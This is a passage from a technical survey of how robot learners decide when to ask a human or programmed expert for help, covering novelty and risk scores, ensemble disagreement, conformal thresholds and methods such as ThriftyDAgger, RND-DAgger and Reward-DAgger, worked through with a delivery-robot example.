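A discriminator leads to the second rule, which raises 70 false alarms in the courtyard and misses all 18 errors at the door. An accurate rejection model leads to the third rule, which does better by 230 points. Avoiding the false alarms accounts for 70 of those points, and asking at the door accounts for the other 160. Missed errors matter more than false alarms here because the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a query.

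Changing the discriminator's threshold would not help. If the door makes up the same share of corridor decisions in the reference set and the new data, its density ratio is 0.91, the same as in the rest of the corridors. A threshold low enough to trigger queries at the door would also trigger them everywhere else.

Removing past errors from the reference set would help. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors worked better when they removed the examples the network had misclassified from the monitor's training data. The robot's original reference set of 1,000 decisions would contain about 22 passes through the door, about 20 of them failures. Without the failures, the door's density ratio rises to about 10, similar to that of the easy parts of the courtyard. A threshold of 5 would then trigger queries at the door and throughout the courtyard, for a daily loss of 120. This eliminates the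 missed cases but not the 70 false alarms. The designer needs to know which past decisions were errors, so this discriminator requires some of the same labels as a rejection model.

### Disagreement as a measure of novelty

Robot learning researchers often measure novelty by *ensemble disagreement*, which is how much actions differ across a deep ensemble of policies trained on the expert's data. Training pushes all the policies towards the expert's action on familiar inputs but doesn't make them agree on unfamiliar ones, so their actions tend to differ there.

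EnsembleDAgger, which Kunal Menda and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this score. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, writes it for K policies as

σ(s) = √[(1/K) Σ (a_k − ā)²],

where a_k is the action of policy k in state s and ā is the average action. Suppose five policies propose steering angles of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in a corridor. Their disagreement is 0.014. If they propose −0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the courtyard, it is 0.30, although the average action is 0.10 in both places.

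Kobayashi points out that a threshold for σ is hard to choose in advance, because nobody knows how far apart the trained policies will be. His method instead starts with a chosen threshold and trains each policy to keep its action within that distance of the expert's, while preventing the policies from all matching the expert exactly.

Policies can agree on a wrong action. If all five have learned to drive straight at the glass door, their disagreement there is close to zero. Cai and colleagues recorded both missed and unnecessary requests in their driving simulator. The disagreement score did not rise before a safety violation in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. Later, once the learner was proficient, the score triggered a request on a curve that the learner was handling correctly.

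### ThriftyDAgger

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) combined ensemble disagreement with a learned estimate of risk. They argued that many robot tasks have bottlenecks, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf, that remain difficult even when familiar. A large difference between the robot's action and the expert's is also a poor guide to risk, because it may be harmless while a gripper moves through open space but make it fail when grasping an object.

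Their risk score comes from a network Q(s, a) that estimates the chance of completing the task if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. Its training target is

- 1 if the state is already a goal state;
- otherwise γ × Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state, a′ is the learner's action there and γ is slightly below 1.

The risk is 1 − Q(s, a). The learner calls the expert when

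disagreement > δ or risk > β,

where δ and β are thresholds. Either condition is enough because the risk estimate is trustworthy only near states in its training data. In an unfamiliar state, the disagreement score can request help even if the risk estimate is wrongly low. The expert keeps control until the learner's proposed action is close to the expert's and the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter limit.

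Because of the factor γ, this "risk" also depends on the distance to the goal. With γ at 0.99, a learner certain to succeed in 100 steps would have a Q of 0.37 and a risk of 0.63. Even a perfect estimate could therefore rate a safe state early in a long task as riskier than a dangerous one near the end.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials. Removing either the novelty score or the risk score reduced this to 49. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) reached 57 and behavioural cloning 24. When the trained learners could also ask for help, the one using both scores succeeded in all 20 trials, the one using only novelty in 18 and the one using only risk in 12.

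The drop to 49 may come partly from having less training data, as well as from worse timing. In successful training episodes, the expert supplied an average of 43.6 actions under the full rule, compared with 35.1 without novelty and 7.8 without risk.

In a user study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task for 350 time steps with each method. Between requests, they played a card-matching game that required concentration, except with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots throughout.

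| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger, a variant with longer interventions | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. Robots also spent the least time idle, averaging 25.8 steps compared with 37.1 for LazyDAgger. The 2021 method became a standard comparison for later work.

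Later results for ThriftyDAgger have been less favourable. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, it was slower than AIM to correct the learner where the expert braked suddenly or turned sharply. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) compared it with a new rule on four tasks with a real robot arm, and found that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well. After two rounds of corrections, policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% of trials, compared with 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% for those trained with the new rule. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so chance may account for some of the differences. The new rule uses a general-purpose model to estimate progress from video, and calls the expert when progress falls sharply or stalls. It rarely interrupts a successful run, but it cannot ask for help before a failure has begun.

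### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested whether asking an expert would help their CoinRun learner after they moved the coin to random places. The expert was a second policy, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Each time the learner asked, the expert chose one action. A run earned 10 if the learner reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

The first five query rules used the learner's confidence. They triggered a query when one of these measures passed a threshold:

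- the probability of the most likely action;
- the *logit* of that action, which is the network's raw output before conversion to a probability;
- the probability of the action the learner actually chose;
- the logit of the chosen action;
- the entropy of the action probabilities.

All five improved on the learner's unaided performance, even with few queries, and did not differ significantly from each other. But the learner rarely asked for help when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. It made most of its queries later, at the far-right wall. In training, reaching the wall had meant reaching the coin and ending the level, so standing at the wall with the level still running was probably the first situation that disturbed its action probabilities.

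Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the one-class score that measures distance from familiar data. It barely beat the confidence rules when applied to the raw images. They suggest the coin is hard to detect because it takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Deep SVDD did clearly better on the features in the learner's penultimate layer, where it triggered queries throughout the level. But the queries had no apparent connection with the coin, and the learner performed only as well as it did when asking at random.

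Random asking probably did well because it spread queries over the whole level. An expert who takes over for a few steps early on can steer the learner towards the coin before the learner runs past it. The feature-based rule may therefore have succeeded more through the timing of its queries than through detecting the changed coin.

To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two rules in the test environment itself. At every step, each rule chose between the learner's action and the expert's. One took the raw image as input and the other took the learner's features. Both performed far better than every earlier rule, including random asking, and even better than the expert in the environment where it had trained. They are impractical because a designer normally can't access the test environment in advance, but their results show that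 the earlier rules could be improved a great deal.

The learner asked the expert in different places under the two trained rules. Under the image-based rule, it asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never with it absent. Under the feature-based rule, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. The feature-based rule tended to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often lay in the rule's training levels, so the expert's jumps there often led to the coin.

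Trinh and colleagues conclude that the learner's features do not represent the coin. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward in training, so the network did not need to encode the coin separately. A rule that uses only those features, or the action probabilities computed from them, would therefore be unable to respond to the coin's position.

The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from where the rules asked for help. Training a small classifier to locate the coin from the learner's features would be a more direct test. The diagnosis also explains only part of the poor results. The trained feature-based rule used the same features as Deep SVDD and did far better, so those features contained enough information to ask well in this environment. The trained rule had learned where the expert's help led to reward, which a measure of novelty does not capture.

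### Does the diagnosis hold elsewhere?

Danesh and colleagues made a similar comparison in 19 environments, with rules trained on the test conditions. In 15 of them, rules that received the raw observation did better than rules that received only the learner's features or action probabilities, so the weakness is common but not universal. The raw observation helped less where the features already described the environment well. Confidence rules beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study, so the CoinRun result does not show which kind of score to choose elsewhere.

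Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could distinguish pictures of dogs from these familiar images. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. In larger networks, even a linear classifier trained on the features of labelled familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder cases.

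They also found a second problem, which may explain why Deep SVDD did poorly on the raw CoinRun images. Even when features capture the relevant difference, they may also capture many irrelevant ones, and an ordinary distance measure counts them all. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised detection performance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what will change.

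Checking the learner's internal features more closely may not help either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an image if the network's internal representation lacks the features its output relies on. This could catch a confident prediction that has no proper basis. In CoinRun, however, the learner probably relies on ledges, obstacles and walls, which are all still there when the coin moves, so the check would find the expected features and accept the image.

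### States that look the same to the learner

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) studies a more extreme case. A car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles may represent an ambulance and a large white car identically. It should pull over only for the ambulance, but its policy has to produce the same action for both. Further training on the same representation cannot solve this, because any change that makes the car pull over for ambulances also makes it pull over for large white cars.

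They call an observation a *blind spot* if the learner's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces that observation. Ordinary novelty detection does not apply, because the ambulance looks like something the learner has often seen. Their method instead learns from an expert who can observe the real state:

1. Let the expert correct the learner while it acts, or demonstrate the task while the method compares the expert's actions with those the learner would have chosen.
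2. Group the resulting labels by what the learner observed.
3. Estimate whether each observation is a blind spot, allowing for misleading labels.
4. Train a classifier to predict blind spots among observations that the expert has not labelled.
5. Ask the expert when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold.

A single correction label marking an action as unacceptable proves that the observation is a blind spot, but it could still be one after any number of acceptable labels. For example, if 5% of large white vehicles are ambulances, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 encounters include none. Demonstrations add another difficulty, because the expert may choose a different action even when the learner's would also have been acceptable.

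Step 4 works only if blind spots are related to features the learner can observe, because the classifier generalises from those features. For example, the car may have no feature for "ambulance", but it can learn that large white vehicles are risky.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games. In one, a version of Flappy Bird, the learner must fly through gaps between pipes and stay low near copper ones, but it cannot tell copper from steel. With an expert who objected only to serious mistakes, the learner scored −316 when it never asked and 13 when it always asked. Using a rule trained on corrections, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125, recovering 58% of the difference. They did not compare the rule with asking at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right moments to ask.

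The source of the labels strongly affected performance. When the expert demonstrated the task and then reviewed the actions on which the learner differed, the learner using the resulting rule asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. In the demonstrations, the expert always flew low near copper pipes, so the data contained no examples of the dangerous states higher up. The rule marked the starting states as safe, and the learner flew high without asking.

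### What the score's input must contain

If two states produce the same input, they get the same score, so the learner asks the expert in both or in neither. More training data, a larger model or a different threshold cannot separate them. More labels can only improve the estimate of the average risk across the states that share that input.

Suppose the delivery robot fails at the glass door when it is shut and gets through when it is open, but its camera images are the same in both cases. If the door is shut on 18 of 20 passes, the average risk is 90%, and the robot should ask every time. The two unnecessary queries raise the daily loss from the 48 that a perfect rule would achieve to the 50 in the table. If the door were shut on only one pass in 20, the average risk would be 5%, below the 10% threshold that these losses imply. The robot should then never ask at the door, and the one crash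 would cause a loss of 10 a day. A sensor that detected the glass would reduce that to 1, the loss from a single query.

The query rule can use a different input from the policy, such as the raw image instead of the policy's features, several seconds of history instead of one frame, or an ultrasonic sensor that the policy ignores. But adding the missing information is not enough by itself. The raw-image version of Deep SVDD had the coin in its input and still barely improved on the confidence rules. A novelty score must also give the relevant difference enough weight, and a rejection model needs labelled failures that involve that difference.

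## Fixed and moving thresholds

A score that responds to the right features still needs a threshold. If the score is a calibrated probability of error, Chow's rule gives the threshold, which is 0.1 for the delivery robot. Most novelty scores are not calibrated probabilities, so designers usually choose the threshold from the scores on familiar data.

### Percentile thresholds

Designers usually run the learner in familiar conditions, record the score at every decision, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The learner then asks whenever a new score is above the threshold. This method requires no expert labels or examples of failure. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) set a 95% threshold this way from 100 familiar runs in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. Their score was the disagreement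 between several networks that each estimate future reward.

By construction, about 5% of familiar inputs exceed the threshold. If the delivery robot makes 900 familiar decisions in a day, the rule flags 45 of them. Suppose it also detects 90% of unfamiliar decisions. How many of its flags are right then depends on how common unfamiliar decisions are:

| Unfamiliar decisions per 1,000 | Unfamiliar decisions flagged | Familiar decisions flagged | Share of flags right about novelty |
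|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The detector and the threshold are the same in every row. A designer who tests a rule on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs will therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags will be right in use.

The change in proportions can also make the rule worse than never asking. Take the original error rates of 2% in the corridors and 30% in the courtyard, with a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a query. On average, each courtyard query then lowers the total penalty by 2, and each corridor query adds 0.8. With 100 courtyard decisions a day, the rule reduces the daily penalty from 480 to 336. With only 10, it raises the penalty from 228 to about 250, because the 49.5 corridor queries add more than the 9 courtyard queries remove. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile would leave about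 10 corridor queries. Even if detection in the courtyard fell to 70%, the daily penalty would then be about 222, slightly lower than the 228 from never asking. The 95th percentile is only a convention, and the procedure does not take the penalties into account.

A percentile of single-decision scores is also of little use for predicting how often whole runs will be flagged. If a delivery takes 50 decisions and each has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 92% of trouble-free deliveries will include at least one. The real share would be lower because scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise and fall together, but the designer can't calculate it from the percentile alone.

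### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that turn a percentile into a guarantee. The designer collects n scores from familiar data and chooses a tolerable rate of false flags, α. The threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. A new score from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores looks like. It does require enough data, because with fewer than 19 scores and α = 0.05 the formula asks for a position beyond the largest score, and there is no usable threshold.

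The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old scores and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

The guarantee limits false flags on familiar inputs but does not ensure that the learner detects failures. A random score would satisfy it, yet the learner would ask the expert on 5% of all inputs and miss 95% of its mistakes.

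Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, apply conformal calibration to whole runs. Their system, FAIL-Detect, sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful robot runs used for calibration, plus a margin. The threshold can therefore be higher at stages of a task where even successful runs score high. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance that it crosses the threshold at any point is at most α.

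They tried several scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. Like ARMADA's designers, they measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on failed runs and the accuracy on successful runs, for which guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. A designer has to choose one score before seeing the results, so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

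The guarantee could fail when conditions changed. In simulation, thresholds calibrated only on familiar runs still worked after the camera moved by 10 centimetres. On the real robot, where the changes included a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that even the successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky, so some of the flags may have been reasonable. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but this requires collecting successful runs where the robot usually fails.

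### When the learner changes its own inputs

A learner that trains on the expert's answers breaks exchangeability, because the threshold determines when it asks, the answers change the policy, and the new policy visits different states with different scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this circular dependence, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

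One repair is to reweight the old data. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) derives the weight for a calibration example with state s and action a:

weight = (how much more often the new policy reaches s) × (how much more often it chooses a in s).

This is a density ratio, and as in the courtyard, no weight can make up for states that the old policy never visited. Weighting whole runs is even harder because the action ratios multiply from step to step. A ratio of 1.1 at every step grows to nearly 14,000 over 100 steps, so one or two calibration runs could determine the threshold.

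*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead adds a margin to the threshold at every update. The margin is the largest change in the policy's actions multiplied by a bound on how much the score can change per unit of action change. If the old threshold is 0.40, the bound is 2 and the largest action change is 0.05, the new threshold is 0.50. The method is for planners that must keep clear of other moving agents, where a wider margin is more cautious. In a query rule, the same correction would be less cautious. A higher threshold means fewer queries, so the expert would get fewer false alarms, but the learner would make more mistakes without asking just after retraining, when the new policy is still untested.

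A third approach gives up on a guarantee for the next decision and settles for one about the long run. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, put an interval around the learner's proposed action and adjust its half-width q whenever the expert supplies a label:

new q = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval and 0 otherwise, γ sets the step size, and p is the probability of getting a label at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a label at every step, a miss increases q by 0.045 and a hit decreases it by 0.005, so q stays level on average when one label in ten is a miss. Dividing by p makes up for steps without labels. The learner asks the expert when the interval is wider than a limit τ.

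The share of misses approaches α for any sequence of inputs, exchangeable or not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee holds in the limit, while real deployments are finite. The guarantee applies to the interval, not to the number of queries, which depends on the designer's choice of τ. The method's advantage was clearest when the expert's behavior changed. After a robot arm had learned to wipe along a straight line, the expert began wiping in zigzags. The expert's labels fell outside the interval, so the interval widened and the learner asked more often. It learned the new motion faster than with EnsembleDAgger. A novelty score on the camera images would have detected little, since only the expert's intention was new.

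### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Retraining can change the scale of the uncertainty score as well as the states the robot visits. Suppose the delivery robot asks for help when its ensemble disagreement exceeds 0.20, and disagreement averages 0.12 in the corridors and 0.36 in the courtyard. If retraining halves every value, the courtyard average falls to 0.18 and the robot usually stops asking there, whether or not it has learned to cross kerbs. If new features double every value, the corridor average rises to 0.24 and the robot usually asks there too, even though it has already mastered the corridors.

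In *ASKDAGGER*, Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025) observed such drift in practice. Uncertainty fell quickly early in training, so thresholds based on older values became too high.

A moving threshold makes it harder to tell whether the learner has improved. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues used their disagreement score to decide whether a four-legged robot was ready to leave the simulator. The first policy, trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or taken from the body, scored above the threshold on data from the real robot. They widened the range to 3 kilograms, retrained the policy and recomputed the threshold, and the robot passed. Because the threshold had also changed, passing did not by itself show that the policy had improved. The hardware trials gave better evidence, as the robot carried a 3-kilogram load over three kinds of floor without a failure.

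### Recomputed percentiles

The most direct remedy is to recompute the percentile after each round of training. *AutoIntervene* does this with six successful expert demonstrations held out of training. It computes two scores by comparison with recordings of successful examples. *Visual support* measures how closely the camera images match the recordings, and *action risk* measures how far the planned movement is from the recorded ones.

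After each round, the system rebuilds its library of recordings with the new policy's image features, runs the new policy on the six demonstrations, and sets the thresholds again. A plan fails the check if its visual support is in the lowest 5% of the demonstration scores or its action risk is in the highest 5%. The system hands control to the operator after two failed checks in a row, a fifth of a second apart.

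This recalibration needs no new expert labels, but its thresholds are ordinary percentiles without a conformal guarantee. The six demonstrations contain many scores, but scores within the same demonstration are correlated, and a 5% guarantee per run would need 19 runs.

The designers tested the system on seven two-armed tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, with 25 unassisted trials per task for each policy:

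| Training data | Average success | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds, operator decides when to take over | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds, AutoIntervene decides | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The times exclude the time the operator spends watching, which only the manual method requires throughout. *AutoIntervene* suggests that operators kept control for too long after a recovery, which added training data from situations the policy already handled. None of the comparisons kept the thresholds at their initial values, so the results support the system as a whole but not recalibration in particular.

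### A constant query rate

A designer can also recompute the percentile on the learner's own latest states. If the learner asks about the highest-scoring 10% of those, the expert gets a predictable amount of work, and ThriftyDAgger lets its user set such a target. But the learner then asks at the same rate however much help it needs. A beginner that would err on 400 of 1,000 decisions asks 100 times, so it still makes at least 300 errors. An accomplished learner that would err on only 10 also asks 100 times, and at least 90 of those queries are false alarms.

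*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* argues against recalibrating the threshold. Its method, CRSAIL, sets a conformal threshold once, from states that the first cloned policy visits, and keeps it fixed. CRSAIL scores each state by its distance to states that the expert has labelled, so the query rate falls as labels accumulate. In experiments, periodic recalibration removed most of that decline.

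The paper states that exchangeability fails once the policy starts changing, and it uses α to adjust the query rate without a strict guarantee. On simulated robots, CRSAIL matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger and up to 65% fewer than earlier selective methods. Its threshold could stay fixed because retraining does not change the distance between two robot positions, although it would change the distance between learned image features. CRSAIL queries the expert only after a run has ended, so the answers can improve the next policy but cannot prevent a mistake during that run.

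### A threshold set by the expert's feedback

The expert's answers can show directly whether the threshold is too high or too low. In ASkDAgger, when the learner asks for help, it shows the expert what it plans to do. The expert approves the plan or rejects it and supplies a better one, so each answer shows whether the query was necessary.

The user chooses a target, such as a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that the learner should ask before 90% of its failures. The system then repeats these steps at every decision:

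1. Take the most recent uncertainty scores and verdicts, going back far enough to include a minimum number of known failures.
2. Fit a straight line to the scores over time and use it to correct older scores for drift.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
4. Use the curve to fill in likely verdicts for decisions on which the learner did not ask.
5. Find the threshold that would have met the target, repeat steps 4 and 5 several times, and take the median.

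The learner also asks at random with probability r, because the expert would otherwise see only plans with high uncertainty. These random queries catch some failures too. If the threshold alone catches a share s of failures, the total share caught is s + r(1 − s). With r = 0.2 and a target of 90%, the threshold needs to catch 87.5%. The total cannot fall below r, so the user cannot set a target below r.

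Luijkx and colleagues tested this gate on handwritten digits, retraining the classifier as labels arrived. It tracked nine different targets closely. Removing individual steps showed which ones mattered:

| Target sensitivity | Full method | Without drift correction | Without filled-in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 23.6% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 65.5% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 62.8% |

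Drift caused small shortfalls, mostly early in training, while missing verdicts caused far larger ones. Without step 4, the system records failures mainly at high uncertainty, underestimates how often they occur elsewhere, and sets the threshold too high. The version without drift correction still used recent data, so a threshold that never moved might have done much worse than the results in the middle column.

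A threshold can meet its sensitivity target even when the score is uninformative. At 90% sensitivity, the learner also queried the expert on 45% of the digits it would have classified correctly. With a useless score, it would have to query 90% of all inputs to catch 90% of failures. With a feedback-driven threshold, such a score leads to unnecessary queries, which the expert will notice, rather than missed failures.

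The gate also maintained its 90% target on four simulated pick-and-place tasks and a real task, inserting bolts into a model engine. These tasks involve a few deliberate actions that an expert can inspect before the robot moves, whereas nobody could approve steering commands ten times a second. FIRE's β adjustment requires less from the expert, who only has to answer yes or no.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

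When the expert takes over after a query, the rule must also determine when the expert hands back control. With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth every few steps if the score hovers around it. Using two thresholds can prevent this, just as a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

LazyDAgger (2021) uses two thresholds for the difference between the learner's action and the expert's. When a classifier predicts that the difference will exceed the higher threshold, the expert takes over. While the expert is in control, the system can measure the real difference, and it returns control to the learner only when that difference has fallen below the lower threshold.

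RND-DAgger uses a waiting period instead of a second threshold to decide when the expert hands back control. The method, introduced in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024), calls the expert when the RND error of the current state exceeds a threshold. The expert keeps control until the error has stayed below that threshold for W consecutive steps. Before each training session, the method resets the threshold to a multiple of the average error on the training data. Biré and colleagues tried multiples from 1 to 4, and 2 worked best in all three of their test environments. W needed more tuning. Its best value was 30 steps in a racing game and 5 in the other two environments.

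The experts in the main tests were programs, and each result averages eight runs:

| Method | Racing success | Maze success | Takeovers in racing | Takeovers in maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 88% | 37% | – | – |
| LazyDAgger | 94% | 58% | 3,437 | 1,238 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 95% | 63% | 2,785 | 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 94% | 72% | 368 | 1,214 |

In racing, RND-DAgger reached the same success as LazyDAgger with about a ninth of the takeovers. In the maze, it needed about as many takeovers but learned more from them. In the third environment, a simulated running robot, cloning alone did almost as well as any other method, which makes it a weak test of learning. Removing the minimum takeover length, W, in that environment raised the number of takeovers from 708 to 1,985 with no clear change in performance.

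Biré and colleagues also used a human expert in the racing game. The learner did about as well as with HG-DAgger for a similar number of demonstrations, but the person spent much less time at the screen because the game could run at high speed between takeovers. They note that this assumes an expert who can take control instantly, which may be impossible or dangerous outside a game.

If the condition for handing back control is too strict, the expert may never hand it back. When Biré and colleagues added a minimum takeover length to LazyDAgger on the running robot, the expert took over once per episode and kept control until the end. LazyDAgger had a similar problem in a test from the AutoIntervene paper. Experimenters moved a box by 5 centimetres just as a robot was about to open its lid, then checked whether each method called the operator after the failed grasp and returned control after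 the recovery. LazyDAgger called the operator in 40% of cases and never returned control at the right moment, because the robot's planned actions remained unlike the operator's throughout the recovery.

RND-DAgger called the operator in 80% of cases, but only 16% of its takeovers were justified, and it interrupted nine of ten undisturbed runs. After the robot regained control, a small rise in the score could immediately return control to the operator. Extending the minimum takeover from 5 steps to 30 delayed these switches but did not prevent them.

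AutoIntervene made no errors in the same test. It sets a stricter standard for regaining control than for keeping it. To regain control, the robot's plans must stay out of the worst 30% of demonstration scores on both measures, instead of the worst 5%. The test used only ten disturbed and ten undisturbed runs for each method, and a system that catches 75% of failures would still catch all ten about once in 18 such tests. AutoIntervene's designers also adapted the rival methods to their own robot. The large differences between methods are probably real, but the perfect score is weak evidence that AutoIntervene is perfectly reliable.

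### Scores that do not depend on the learner

In Li and colleagues' simulated tests of Reward-DAgger, recalibrating each of three rival detectors took 50 new runs after every round of training. On a real robot, with 20 runs per round, the detectors' calibration was so unstable that Li and colleagues left them out. This may be because the conformal formula needs at least 19 successful runs to set a 5% threshold per run, and a policy that succeeds 40% of the time produces about 8 in 20.

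They argue that a threshold can stay fixed if retraining the learner doesn't affect the score. Reward-DAgger's progress estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, meet this condition because they come from a separate model that makes no use of the policy's confidence or internal features. The exact conditions for calling the expert are:

- *A drop.* Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily, and it is now at least 0.05 below its recent peak. This catches a dropped object.
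- *A plateau.* Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend. This catches a gripper that keeps missing.

The method measures the trend by ranking the progress values and correlating the ranks with time. The correlation is +1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. The method detects a drop only if the correlation is below −0.9, and a plateau only if it is below 0.

Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks, then used them unchanged on eight tasks, four simulated and four real, with two kinds of policy. Six of those eight had not been used to choose the settings. Choosing the settings on several tasks at once was important, because settings chosen on a single task transferred unreliably and, in the worst case, delayed detection by 53% at the same accuracy.

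With settings chosen separately for each of the four simulated tasks, Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest of any method on each task. Using shared settings instead made little difference to accuracy. On the two simulated tasks not used to choose the shared settings, accuracy was 1.3 points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other than with settings tuned to the task in the same way.

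Higher accuracy also meant later alarms. On one task, the fastest settings with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80 raised the alarm 18% of the way through a failed run on average, while the fastest with at least 0.95 raised it at 39%.

For the real tasks, Li and colleagues also report the *return on human effort*:

return = share of runs that succeed with help available / (1 + share of runs in which the expert steps in).

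A robot that succeeds in 90% of runs and gets help in 40% of runs scores 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The table below lists the returns after two rounds of corrections alongside the earlier success rates without help. It also includes Diff-DAgger, which bases its score on the policy's uncertainty about its next movement.

| Task | Success before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
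| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80%, 0.64 | 55%, 0.51 | 70%, 0.60 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40%, 0.59 | 25%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.48 |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45%, 0.65 | 50%, 0.53 | 30%, 0.53 |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90%, 0.77 | 80%, 0.56 | 80%, 0.77 |

Reward-DAgger was the only method that improved the policy in every round on all four tasks, though some gains were only 5 points. The returns are partly hypothetical, because a person judged whether the expert could still have saved the run when called.

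The highest possible return on human effort is 1/(2 − P), where P is the probability that the policy succeeds alone. Reaching it requires calling the expert in every run that would otherwise fail, early enough to save it, and in no other runs. This limit is 0.63 for the marker and 0.65 for the bread, and Reward-DAgger came close to both. For the blocks and the basket, it achieved 0.64 and 0.77, well below the limits of 0.83 and 0.91. On these easier tasks, the robot must have called the expert in runs that would have succeeded, missed failures, or called too late to save the run.

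Once a policy is good, preventing its remaining failures also raises the return only slightly. A block-stacking robot that succeeds 80% of the time and never asks has a return of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.83 for perfect help. The return is therefore suitable for comparing rules for the same learner, but it is a poor guide to whether the learner should ask at all when failures are serious.

Reward-DAgger reacts only after trouble has begun, and Li and colleagues report that failed grasps may continue for several seconds before the plateau rule responds. This delay is acceptable when the robot can try again with help. A delivery robot that tips over at a kerb would show a clear drop in progress, but by then the operator could do little. Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts an action's outcome before the robot takes it, though that model would have to be reliable in the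 situations where the policy is not.

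## What a query costs and what its answer is worth

A delivery robot that asks for help at every kerb loses 30 a day to queries, far less than the 300 it would lose by crossing 30 kerbs alone. If it also learns from the operator's answers, it can eventually stop asking. Suppose 20 answers teach it to cross kerbs reliably. The robot then asks at the first 20 kerbs and crosses every later one without help. Over 30 days, it loses 9,000 if it never asks, 900 if it asks every time, and 20 if it asks only until it has learned.

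### How often a situation will recur

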